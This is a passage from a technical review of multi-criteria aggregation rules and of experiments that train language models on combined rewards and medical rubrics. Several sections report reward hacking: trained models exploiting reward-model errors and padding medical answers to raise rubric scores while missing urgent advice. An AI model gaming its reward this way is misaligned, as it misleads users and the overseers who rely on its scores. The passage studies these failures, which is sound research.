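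Scores on comparable scales can avoid Arrow's result, because the theorem covers only rules that use rankings and ignore the size of the differences. Suppose the scores for accuracy, caution and brevity behind the cycle are X = (9, 4, 5), Y = (8, 9, 4) and Z = (1, 5, 6). The totals are 18, 21 and 12, so Y wins. If the developer marks brevity out of 100 instead of 10, the totals become 63, 57 and 66, and Z wins. Adding scores therefore resolves the cycle only if the developer can justify the scales.

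Another approach is to give up transitivity. Amartya Sen's *Pareto extension rule* treats two options as tied unless one is Pareto-better. In the cycle, X, Y and Z all tie. But ties no longer carry over from one pair to the next. In the explanations example, A = (10, 0) ties with B, and B ties with (9, 0), but A beats (9, 0). *Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals* (Suzuki, 2026) adapts Sen's rule to cases such as ranking researchers by the success of their joint work in several fields. Suzuki also proves that some reasonable requirements for such rankings conflict, including the requirement that a researcher who ranks higher on research and no lower on teaching should rank higher overall.

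### Agents that vote among moral theories

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) uses moral theories as its criteria. Utilitarianism counts all harm, whereas deontology, in the paper's simplified version, counts only harm that the agent causes. Each theory has a *credence*, the designer's degree of belief in it. Adding the theories' scores, weighted by credence, would require a common unit, and Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that one exists. They propose instead that each theory should have influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the scale of its scores.

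In Ecoffet and Lehman's first method, *Nash voting*, a separate learner represents each theory. All learners get the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and the method scales each learner's votes by the credence in its theory. They tested this on grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit a group of people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. The theory with the higher credence always won, however large the group, because both learners spent their whole budget on the single decision. When the agent faced two decisions in a row, the learners saved votes in case the second mattered more.

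In another version, the agent could push a man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism favoured pushing and deontology favoured doing nothing. Diverting the trolley was a reasonable compromise, but Nash voting essentially never chose it.

Their second method, *variance voting*, does not allow tactical votes. It picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

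$$\sum_i C_i \, \frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $C_i$ is the credence of theory $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the expected total score of action $a$ in state $s$ under that theory, $\mu_i(s)$ is the average of that score over the available actions, and $\sigma_i$ is the typical spread of the scores. This method did choose the compromise when the credences were similar.

Variance voting can be affected by irrelevant alternatives, because adding an option can change the spread of a theory's scores even if nobody would choose that option. In a simplified, one-step trolley case, utilitarianism and deontology each have a credence of one half, and the group on the track is equally likely to contain 3 or 11 people. Utilitarianism scores diverting the trolley at −1 and doing nothing at minus the size of the group. Deontology scores them at −1 and 0. With 11 people on the track, the agent diverts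 the trolley because, after rescaling, the utilitarian margin for diverting is 2.8 and the deontological margin against it is 2.

Ecoffet and Lehman then add a "doomsday" button, which they score at −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. Pressing it is not the best option under either theory, but adding it multiplies the utilitarian spread by about 39 and the deontological spread by 9. The margins shrink to 0.07 and 0.22, and the agent does nothing. A designer could delete such an obviously bad option, but Ecoffet and Lehman do not see how to extend this remedy to less obvious cases.

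Once the spreads are fixed, variance voting is a weighted sum, so it cannot choose C over A and B either. Its weights are also questionable for ordinary criteria, because when all the available answers are almost equally accurate, dividing by the small spread in accuracy magnifies differences that hardly matter.

### Reviewers who contradict themselves as a group

A related problem arises when a company combines judgments on connected questions. Suppose three reviewers each judge whether an answer could cause harm, whether every answer that could cause harm needs a warning, and whether this answer needs one.

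| | Could cause harm | Harmful answers need a warning | This answer needs a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each reviewer's are consistent. The company could vote on the first two questions and deduce that the answer needs a warning, or vote on the last question alone and conclude that it doesn't. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example of the same form about climate forecasts and shows that numerical estimates can also become inconsistent when combined by median or average. In its example, three experts estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. The median estimates of the first two imply a GDP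 of 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion.

Dietrich and List still find that the median performs reasonably well overall. It only requires that scores can be ranked from low to high, and a few extreme estimates barely change it. These are good reasons to use it to combine several judges' scores on one criterion. It would be a poor rule for combining different criteria, because an answer that scores 9 for accuracy, 8 for brevity and 0 for caution has a median of 8 despite the 0.

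### Ranges to meet instead of scores to maximise

An agent does not have to look for the highest-ranked option at all. In the approach of Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, the user specifies an *aspiration set*, which contains all acceptable combinations of expected totals. The agent only has to end up somewhere inside it. In their example, a shopper wants ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, for at most one euro each:

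$$\{(o, a, c) : o, a \ge 0;\ c \le o + a = 10\}$$

Here $o$ and $a$ are the numbers of oranges and apples, and $c$ is the cost. An eleventh apple does not improve the outcome. The agent never combines fruit and money into one number, because the user's set already specifies which trade-offs are acceptable.

The agent first works out which totals it can reach by mixing a few reference policies. At each step it picks a candidate action freely. If that action would take the expected totals outside the aspiration set, the agent randomises between it and actions that err in other directions, so that the average stays inside. It then adjusts the set for the remaining steps. With one criterion, a target of 4 and two actions worth 0 and 10, it would choose the action worth 10 40% of the time. Dima and colleagues prove that this procedure meets any aspiration the reference policies can reach.

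Because the agent is free to choose among acceptable actions, it can favour safer ones, such as those that resemble human behaviour or avoid situations where a malfunction could cause a great deal of disorder. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising even these measures of safety. They suggest choosing at random, with safer actions more likely, because a random acceptable action is unlikely to be harmful in some unusual way.

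The guarantee concerns averages, so a range of 3 to 5 for both accuracy and clarity admits C but also admits the coin toss between A and B. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions with less variable results. They also allow criteria that record whether an event happens. For example, an explanation could score 1 if its accuracy or clarity is below 3, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is then the probability of a bad explanation. A limit of 5% would rule out the coin toss, which produces a bad explanation every time.

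Rescaling a criterion does not affect the guarantee as long as the user rescales the range with it. However, the method requires a model of the environment and a user who knows what is acceptable, and the agent must never be able to return to an earlier state. The method also only requires the agent to stay in range, so if the range starts at (3, 3), the agent may score (3, 3) even when it could score (5, 5) just as easily.

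### The rules side by side

In this table, "can deadlock" means that a rule may select nothing or favour inaction, and "shows who lost" means that the rule's result identifies which criterion gave way.

| Rule | Allows compensation | Needs common scales | Can deadlock | Shows who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes, without limit | Yes, common units | No | No, gives only a total |
| Strict lexical priority | Never for a higher criterion | No | No | Yes, the criteria below the deciding one |
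| Thresholds | Only above the minimums | No, but a minimum on each scale | Yes, if nothing passes | Yes, for rejected options |
| Maximin | No | Yes, common levels | Yes, may favour inaction | Yes, the lowest score |
| Soft maximin | Yes, for small losses | Yes | Yes, may favour inaction | No, gives only a total |
| Product | Yes, unless a score is zero | No, but a meaningful zero | Yes, if every option has a zero | No, gives only a total |
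| Majority vote | Yes, by winning on more criteria | No | Yes, in a cycle | Yes, the outvoted criteria |
| Variance voting | Yes | No, derives its own from the spread | No | No, gives only a total |
| Aspiration range | Only within the range | No | Yes, if the range is out of reach | No, treats all results in range alike |

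## Experiments in training on several reward signals

To train a language model on several criteria, researchers can combine the rewards, the training updates to the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), or several finished models. A weighted sum is the simplest option, so researchers should compare any other method with a weighted sum whose weights they have tuned just as carefully.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

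Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated helpfulness from harmlessness before training began. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or harmful, checking 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for each criterion. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the harmlessness rankings. They also used the safe and harmful labels to train the cost model to score harmful answers above zero and safe ones below.

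Ideally, no answer would have a positive cost. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every answer, the researchers limited the average instead:

$$\max_\theta J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $J_R$ is the average reward, and $J_C$ is the average cost plus a constant that sets how strict the limit is. Training then maximises $J_R - \lambda J_C$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the model breaches the limit and falls once it complies. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that handle more than text, gives the update as

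$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \lambda_k J_C(\theta_k)$$

The penalty grows faster the longer the breach lasts. For example, if $\lambda$ starts at 1, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $J_C$ stays at 2, the multiplier rises to 1.22, 1.56 and 2.13 in three updates.

At any given moment, this method trains on a weighted sum. The developer sets a limit on harm, which is easier to explain and defend than a weight, and the algorithm searches for the weight that enforces it. However, a limit on the average lets safe answers offset harmful ones. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that try to prevent this. One requires a high-confidence guarantee, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs.

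Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model, through three rounds of this training. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. Human evaluators found the final model significantly more helpful and more harmless than the original. Dai and colleagues also report that the moving multiplier balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than a fixed weighting. In principle, though, a developer could use the multiplier's final value as a fixed weight, so the main benefit over a well-tuned sum may be that developers don't have to search for that value by hand.

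### Averaging models and averaging judges

A multiplier still produces one model with one trade-off. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, wanted a whole range of trade-offs without training a model for each. They trained one copy of a language model per reward, all from the same starting point, and then averaged the copies' parameters. With parameters $\theta_1$ from training on completeness and $\theta_2$ from training on factual accuracy, the combined model is

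$$\theta = \lambda_1 \theta_1 + \lambda_2 \theta_2, \qquad \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = 1$$

(This $\lambda$ is a mixing proportion, unrelated to the multiplier above.) It is surprising that this works, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues attribute it to the shared starting point, which keeps the copies close enough for the models between them to work well.

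The experiment compared parameter averaging with training on weighted sums of the rewards, which takes a separate run for each weighting. Both methods trained LLaMA-7B to summarize texts, and the reward models used in training also scored the results. The measure was the area between each method's Pareto front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Averaging scored 0.367 on news articles, against 0.340 for the weighted sums, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, against 1.186. The two methods performed about equally well, but averaging needed only two training runs and let users choose the proportions afterwards.

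Rame and colleagues also averaged four models for a chat assistant, but the four reward models all scored answers on the same criterion, adequacy, and differed mainly in how their makers had built and trained them. Their image-captioning test used five scores for overlap with human captions, which was closer to measuring one criterion in five ways than to testing conflicting criteria such as brevity and caution.

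Using several reward models to judge the same quality can still help, as the earlier example with three of them showed. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested *ensembles* of reward models and found that they reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when the reward models came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in their final training. Even then, the reward models shared some errors, and language models trained on their scores learned to exploit those errors.

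### How a summed reward loses information

Much recent training uses *group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO compares each answer's total reward $r_j$ with the group's average and divides the difference by the spread:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The result, $A_j$, is the answer's *advantage*. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. An older method, *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), needs an extra model to predict how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it is simpler and uses less compute.

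*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that when rewards are summed, an answer that meets two criteria can get the same training signal as one that meets only one. Suppose an answer earns one point for being correct and one for following the required format, and each group has two answers. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the two answers score 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.71, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If they score 0 and 2, the distances from the average and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same.

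The proposed fix normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they do not grow with the number of rewards. The table omits this rescaling and shows only the size of each advantage. The better answer's advantage is positive and the other's is negative.

| Totals of the two answers | GRPO on the sum | Sum, without dividing by the spread | Each reward normalised separately |
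|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 and 1, each meeting a different criterion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Not dividing by the spread also fixes this case, as the third column shows. But Liu and colleagues say that with larger groups or more rewards, this change preserves far fewer distinctions than their method does. In their tool-use experiment, the model trained with this change matched the one trained with their method on correctness but never learned the format.

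The last row shows a limit of the repair. Liu and colleagues claim that separate normalisation also helps when totals tie. In their example, two answers meet only the first criterion and a third meets only the second. By their own formula, the normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first criterion and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second, so each answer's scores add up to zero and the tie remains. Unequal weights would break the tie, but they would also break it in an ordinary weighted sum.

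Separate normalisation also changes how much each criterion counts. In a group of 16 answers, one that fails the format check gets −3.75 for format if all the others pass, but only −0.97 if half the group fails. Variance voting, which Ecoffet and Lehman used for moral theories, has the same property because it also divides by the spread. The extra pressure on a rare failure may be useful, but the balance between criteria then shifts from question to question in a way no developer chose.

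The experiments still favour the repair. With it, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model learning to call software tools, scored higher on both correctness and format than with GRPO on the sum, across five runs. The mathematics experiments rewarded correct answers and staying within a length limit. Two models, of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, improved their accuracy on problems from AIME, an American competition, by up to 6.3% and 2.3% more, respectively, than with GRPO, and also kept more answers short. Under GRPO, the correctness score began to fall after about 400 training steps. A coding test added a third reward, for avoiding bugs, and had similar results. Many of the scores came from known answers and mechanical checks, so these results depend less on a judge's taste than most in this field.

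The main baseline was a plain sum, but Liu and colleagues also tested different weights. If one criterion is much easier than the other, as keeping an answer short is easier than solving the problem, the model often learns the easy one first, whatever the weights. In their tests, giving correctness a larger weight worked less well than a conditional reward, which counts brevity only if the answer's correctness score reaches a set threshold.

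Other papers already use separate normalisation, including *APE* (2026), which rewrites prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which trains a search agent.

### When updates pull in opposite directions

Even with well-scaled rewards, changes that improve one criterion may damage another. A criterion's *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the parameters improves it most. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient is (4, 1) for quality and (−1, 1) for conciseness. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined step is (3, 1). This step improves quality but makes the model less concise, because the change to the first parameter reduces conciseness more than the change to the second increases it. A step of (1, 2) would improve both criteria.

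Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, look for steps of the second kind. Their method, RACO, uses no reward model and instead learns each criterion directly from pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. It starts from the weighted step and moves it a limited distance in the direction that most helps the criterion doing worst. An earlier version of this correction could go too far towards a criterion with a small weight, so RACO caps each criterion's share of the correction at that criterion's weight.

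The two criteria often conflicted in Chen and colleagues' training data, where the better summary was also the longer one in 60% of about 93,000 pairs. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B on these pairs with five different weightings and compared RACO with an ordinary weighted sum at each. With unequal weights, the weighted sum generally improved the favoured criterion at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both. RACO also had the better Pareto front for both models. This is one of the fairer comparisons with weighted sums, although they also tuned the size of RACO's correction for each family of models, a setting the weighted sum does not have.

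Their results for helpfulness and harmlessness are less clear. GPT-5.1 judged RACO's answers against those of the weighted sum and another method. It preferred RACO's in 53% to 77% of cases when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, but in only 47% to 71% when the weights were equal. Chen and colleagues explain that they had told the judge to put harmlessness first. That instruction was itself an aggregation rule, and it did not match the weights used in training.

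RACO's convergence theorem shows that if training converges, it ends at a point where no small change would improve the weighted sum either. RACO takes a different route and may reach a better point of this kind, but the theorem does not show that it can reach compromises that a weighted sum cannot.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (*VC-Soup*, 2026) instead remove conflicts from the data. They score each pair of answers by how much the criteria agree, discard low-scoring pairs, train one model per criterion on the rest, and average the models' parameters. With two criteria, the strictest setting they describe keeps only pairs in which the preferred answer wins on both. The filtering should make the models easier to combine, but it also removes the examples that could teach a model what to do when criteria conflict, which would be most of Chen and colleagues' summary pairs.

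Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, argue that avoiding conflict between criteria makes training too cautious, because a model may have to get worse on one criterion for a while before it can reach a much better balance. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, compares each criterion's loss with the gains on the others. If the others gain enough overall, it shrinks or ignores the loss. They describe this as a negotiation in which a majority can break a stalemate.

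With only two criteria, however, the majority is a single criterion. Suppose an answer has an advantage of 1 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, with equal weights. A weighted sum gives −1, so training discourages the answer. At the low settings of the leniency parameter that worked best in Tan and colleagues' tests, the lenient rule discounts almost all of the −3 and gives about 0.5, so training encourages the answer. The rule discounts the same share of a loss however large it is. It therefore lets a gain on one criterion offset a loss on the other more easily than a weighted sum does, which is the opposite of the effect of the rising penalty in *Safe RLHF*. Tan and colleagues expect the leniency to fade as training settles, but acknowledge that it could last a long time when training is noisy.

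The experiments used Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3.2, another language model, rated the answers out of ten, and the larger model averaged 7.49 for helpfulness and harmlessness together. The best of the other multi-criteria methods averaged 7.03, less than the 7.13 of a model trained on only one of the two criteria. The weighted sum appears only as a version of the method with the leniency switched off. It levelled off at lower rewards, but nobody seems to have tuned it as a competing method.

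A test with humour and helpfulness raises doubts about how well the method follows its weights. Raising the leniency parameter from 0.01 to 0.05 barely changed the total score, but the humour score rose from 0.97 to 1.69 and the helpfulness score fell from 1.71 to 0.83. Tan and colleagues note that researchers have no accepted way to check whether a model follows the trade-off it was given or merely exploits its reward models.

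### Choosing which weights to train on

A developer can also train one model to follow any weighting that a user requests. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." They vary these weights during training and reward the model with the matching weighted sum of the reward signals. When someone asked which animals they could hunt for fun, the model listed some if all the weight was on helpfulness. With equal weights, it also advised them to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

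The result depends on which reward weightings are used in training. Mostly balanced weightings worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but failed for humour and helpfulness, where weightings near the extremes did better. Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, adjusts the mix of weightings during training. It tests the model on a small batch of weightings, finds where the weighted score is lowest, and makes similar weightings more common in the next round.

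MAESTRO's main benefit is that it needs less computing time. Using LLaMA-2-7B and one type of graphics processor, it took about 9 hours of computing to train for harmlessness and helpfulness. Averaging separately trained models in the style of *Rewarded soups* took 18.5 hours, and eleven separate runs with a weighted sum took 102. Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO's front matched or exceeded that of the eleven runs, but their tables of results over five repetitions omit those runs. In the tables, MAESTRO clearly leads the methods that needed less computing than those runs in both chat tasks. In summarization, its lead in front quality was only 1.478 to 1.470, well within the variation between repetitions.

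MAESTRO is a weighted sum, so its success is partly evidence that weighted sums work well when a model is trained on enough different weights. The user still sets those weights, whereas *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to choose them for each prompt. Part of that network's target is based on the scores of the model's own answers. With the formula's setting at 1, scores of 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness become weights of 0.73 and 0.27 in this part of the target. This may make training steadier, but it favours whatever the model already does well, which is a poor guide to what people want.

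Lee and colleagues also rescored every method's answers with reward models that had not been used in training, a check that is rare in these experiments. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the front of a rival method, Rewards-in-Context, collapsed. That method had apparently learned to score well on two particular reward models rather than to be helpful and harmless, which a front drawn from the training scores alone would not have shown.

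### What small models and pairs of criteria can show

This table compares the main experiments on the number of criteria, the comparison with a weighted sum, and the source of the scores.

| Method | Most criteria at once | Compared with a weighted sum | Who or what scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 2 | Better than a fixed weighting, according to its developers | People, and reward and cost models |
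| Rewarded soups | 2 distinct criteria in text | Roughly a tie, at lower cost | The training reward models |
| Separate normalisation (GDPO) | 3 | Better than a plain sum | Mostly known answers and mechanical checks |
| RACO | 2 | Better fronts over five weightings | Held-out pairs, reward models, GPT-5.1 |
| Pareto-Lenient Consensus | 3 | Better than its own version without leniency | The training reward models, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
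| MAESTRO | 3 | As good or better than eleven runs, at lower cost | Training and held-out reward models |

The language models in these six experiments have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial systems. Some findings should still apply to larger models. Dividing by the spread erases the difference between totals of 1 and 2 in any model, and a developer of a large system can check for this before training starts. The size of the improvements is much less certain. A larger model may find answers that satisfy both criteria where a small one has to choose between them. It may also be better at exploiting a reward model's errors, which would make the scores less reliable.

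Two criteria are also an easy case for the weighted sum, because a developer can try many weights. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide the weight between two criteria, 66 among three, and 92,378 among ten. Methods that avoid this search would be most useful with many criteria, but none of these experiments trained a language model on more than three clearly different ones.

Helpfulness and harmlessness are also an unusual pair. A refusal can count as perfectly harmless even when the question is about legal hunting, so part of the measured conflict may come from reward models that score caution as safety. In Lee and colleagues' summarization task, by contrast, the two reward models' scores were almost independent, so there was little trade-off to learn. Several of the tests also share a dataset, since RACO, Pareto-Lenient Consensus and MAESTRO all used BeaverTails, a set of questions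 and answers that shares several creators with *Safe RLHF*. Their successes on it are therefore weaker evidence than successes on three unrelated tasks would be.

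## Experiments with checklists as rewards

A *rubric* is a written checklist that a judge, usually another language model, uses to mark an answer. Developers use rubrics as rewards for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check whether an answer is right, and they usually add up the marks. A rubric can contain thirty items, whereas the main experiments in the last section trained language models on at most three clearly different criteria. Rubrics are therefore a harder test of the weighted sum, although each item is much narrower than a criterion such as helpfulness.

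### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each medical or scientific question its own rubric. A language model wrote the items from a reference answer and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the label determined the item's weight $w_i$. During training, a judge decided whether an answer satisfied each item. With $s_i$ equal to 1 if it did and 0 if it did not, the reward was

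$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

GRPO then made the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq (a unit of dose), but correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous, so the recommended dose in the reference answer is about 150 mEq. The table shows the numerical weights published with this example and the marks for two invented answers. It omits a one-point penalty item.

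| Item | Weight | Thorough answer that names no dose | Right dose and the reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the standard formula | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's data | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Interprets the test result | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 17 | 9 |

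The first answer scores 77% without answering the question, and the second scores 41%.

Rubrics still helped in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. With rubrics, the model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than when it was trained on marks out of ten that a judge gave without a rubric. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of adding up items. However, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, and HealthBench scores are themselves rubric scores, so the test could easily have missed any damage that rubrics do not measure.

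### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) adds a second measure to look for such damage. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on summed medical rubrics and scored it on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation, the kind of score this training raises. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. They test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by clearly telling them that they need emergency care.

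Average coverage across three training runs rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while average appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers repeated the runs, most of the drop in appropriateness, about 20 points, came in the first 50 of 300 steps.

The trained model wrote about four times as much as the untrained one. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for that conversation, one of which was that wordiness should not distract the user from seeking care.

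The researchers could see the incentive for this before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, a smaller change than the 1.1 points from rewording an answer. Developers can run this test on any rubric with few resources, and here it predicted the failure fairly well.

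### Length, data and the way of adding up

The researchers then changed one thing at a time. All the trained models in this table used the same medical questions.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of the items | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with a strong penalty for drift | 49.3 | 28.4 |
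| Same items, in groups that must pass as a whole | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Length alone does not explain the fall, because the lower limit made answers 42% shorter and appropriateness barely changed. The researchers also tripled the weight of critical items and gave formatting no weight, but this did not help either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) treats weighting and aggregation as separate choices. When item scores are summed, an answer can still miss a heavily weighted item and make up for it on other items.

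The KL penalty lowers the reward as the model's output drifts from that of the original model. At its strongest setting, the penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the model from learning much. At weaker settings, appropriateness stayed below 28.

To test whether the data was at fault, the researchers trained the model to imitate ready-made answers from the same collection as the rubrics, and its appropriateness rose to 66.3. The collection's creators had picked each of those answers as the best of six by rubric score, so here too rubric scores may be good enough for choosing answers but not for training. However, the result is better evidence that the questions were sound than that the rubric items were, because imitation also copies whatever else was good about the answers.

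DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the scores in the table, and GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another company, ranked the models in nearly the same order. Both judges also compared pairs of medical answers without a rubric. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66% and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

For the last two rows of the table, the researchers kept the wording of every item and changed only how the items counted. Grouping the items recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and giving a single overall mark recovered slightly more.

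### Groups that pass or fail as a whole

The method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes, ProRubric, goes further than regrouping. Before training, a language model sorts the items of each rubric into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short paragraph. A group earns its points only if all its items hold:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of items in group $k$, and $W_k$ is the sum of the absolute values of their weights. $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with item $i$ and 0 otherwise, so one failure makes the whole product zero. Suppose a group has five items and a model satisfies each one 80% of the time, independently. The model earns the group's points 33% of the time. Learning to satisfy one item every time would raise this to 41%, but the same improvement would add almost nothing if the model usually failed the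 other four.

Each paragraph ends with a *failure clause*, which names something that makes an answer fail that group, however good the rest of the answer is. For example, one rubric concerns a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 items became four groups: recognising an emergency (59 points), explaining possible causes (118), describing the tests to expect (36) and communicating clearly (20). An answer fails the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

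Points still add up across groups, so an answer that fails the emergency group and passes the other three gets 174 of 233 points, or 75%. In this example, the method prevents compensation within the emergency group, but it deducts only about a quarter of the points for the most dangerous failure.

The model trained with ProRubric scored 35.0 for coverage and 36.8 for appropriateness. Both scores were higher than after training on the sum, but appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's, and answers still averaged 9,800 characters. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. Its appropriateness was 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training on the sum and 45.8 after training with ProRubric. In the edit test, ProRubric's reward fell by 5.8 points when an answer was edited to recommend a needless high-risk test, a change the sum had not penalized. It fell by only 2.2 points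 when the key advice was deleted, perhaps because the untrained model's answers already failed many groups and had few points to lose.

Strict pass-or-fail scoring may not be the important part. A version with partial credit for each group scored 36.3 for appropriateness, and a single overall mark, with no groups or rewriting, did as well as ProRubric in medicine at both model sizes. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results with a single mark. The evidence against scoring items one by one and adding them up is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement. A single mark does not show which criterion failed, whereas ProRubric keeps a separate verdict for each group.

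Combining ProRubric with the strong penalty for drift brought appropriateness to 53.6 and coverage to 28.4. This small gain in coverage had almost no downside and is probably the most attractive result for a cautious developer. The sum with the same penalty had equal coverage but scored 4.3 points lower on appropriateness. The researchers report that this difference fell short of the 5-point minimum lead they had set beforehand.

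### Missing items or a bad sum

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already found a similar reversal and attributed it to incomplete rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward that summed a strong judge's scores on medical rubrics. Three leading models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but the original's on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

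Their explanation is that a rubric can easily list what an answer should contain, but nobody can list every way it might be misleading or bloated. They classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, while 8.6% went to correctness or to avoiding unwanted content. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which a system sacrifices whatever its reward leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and did not test whether adding the missing items would help.

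The regrouping experiment kept every item word for word, so both rubrics have exactly the same gaps, and its result is hard to explain by missing items alone. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also contains good evidence that missing items matter. The researchers added one item to every rubric, which required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With an ordinary sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as regrouping did. With ProRubric, it raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. That is close to the 45.0 expected if the two remedies worked entirely separately, so they seem to fix largely different problems.

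The extra item was an unusually good match for the test because it requires nearly the same thing as the physician criteria, and it carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight. A vaguer item with a small weight would probably help less. For example, Gunjal and colleagues found that removing all the pitfall items left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2. They suspect that the language model had written pitfalls too vague to catch real mistakes.

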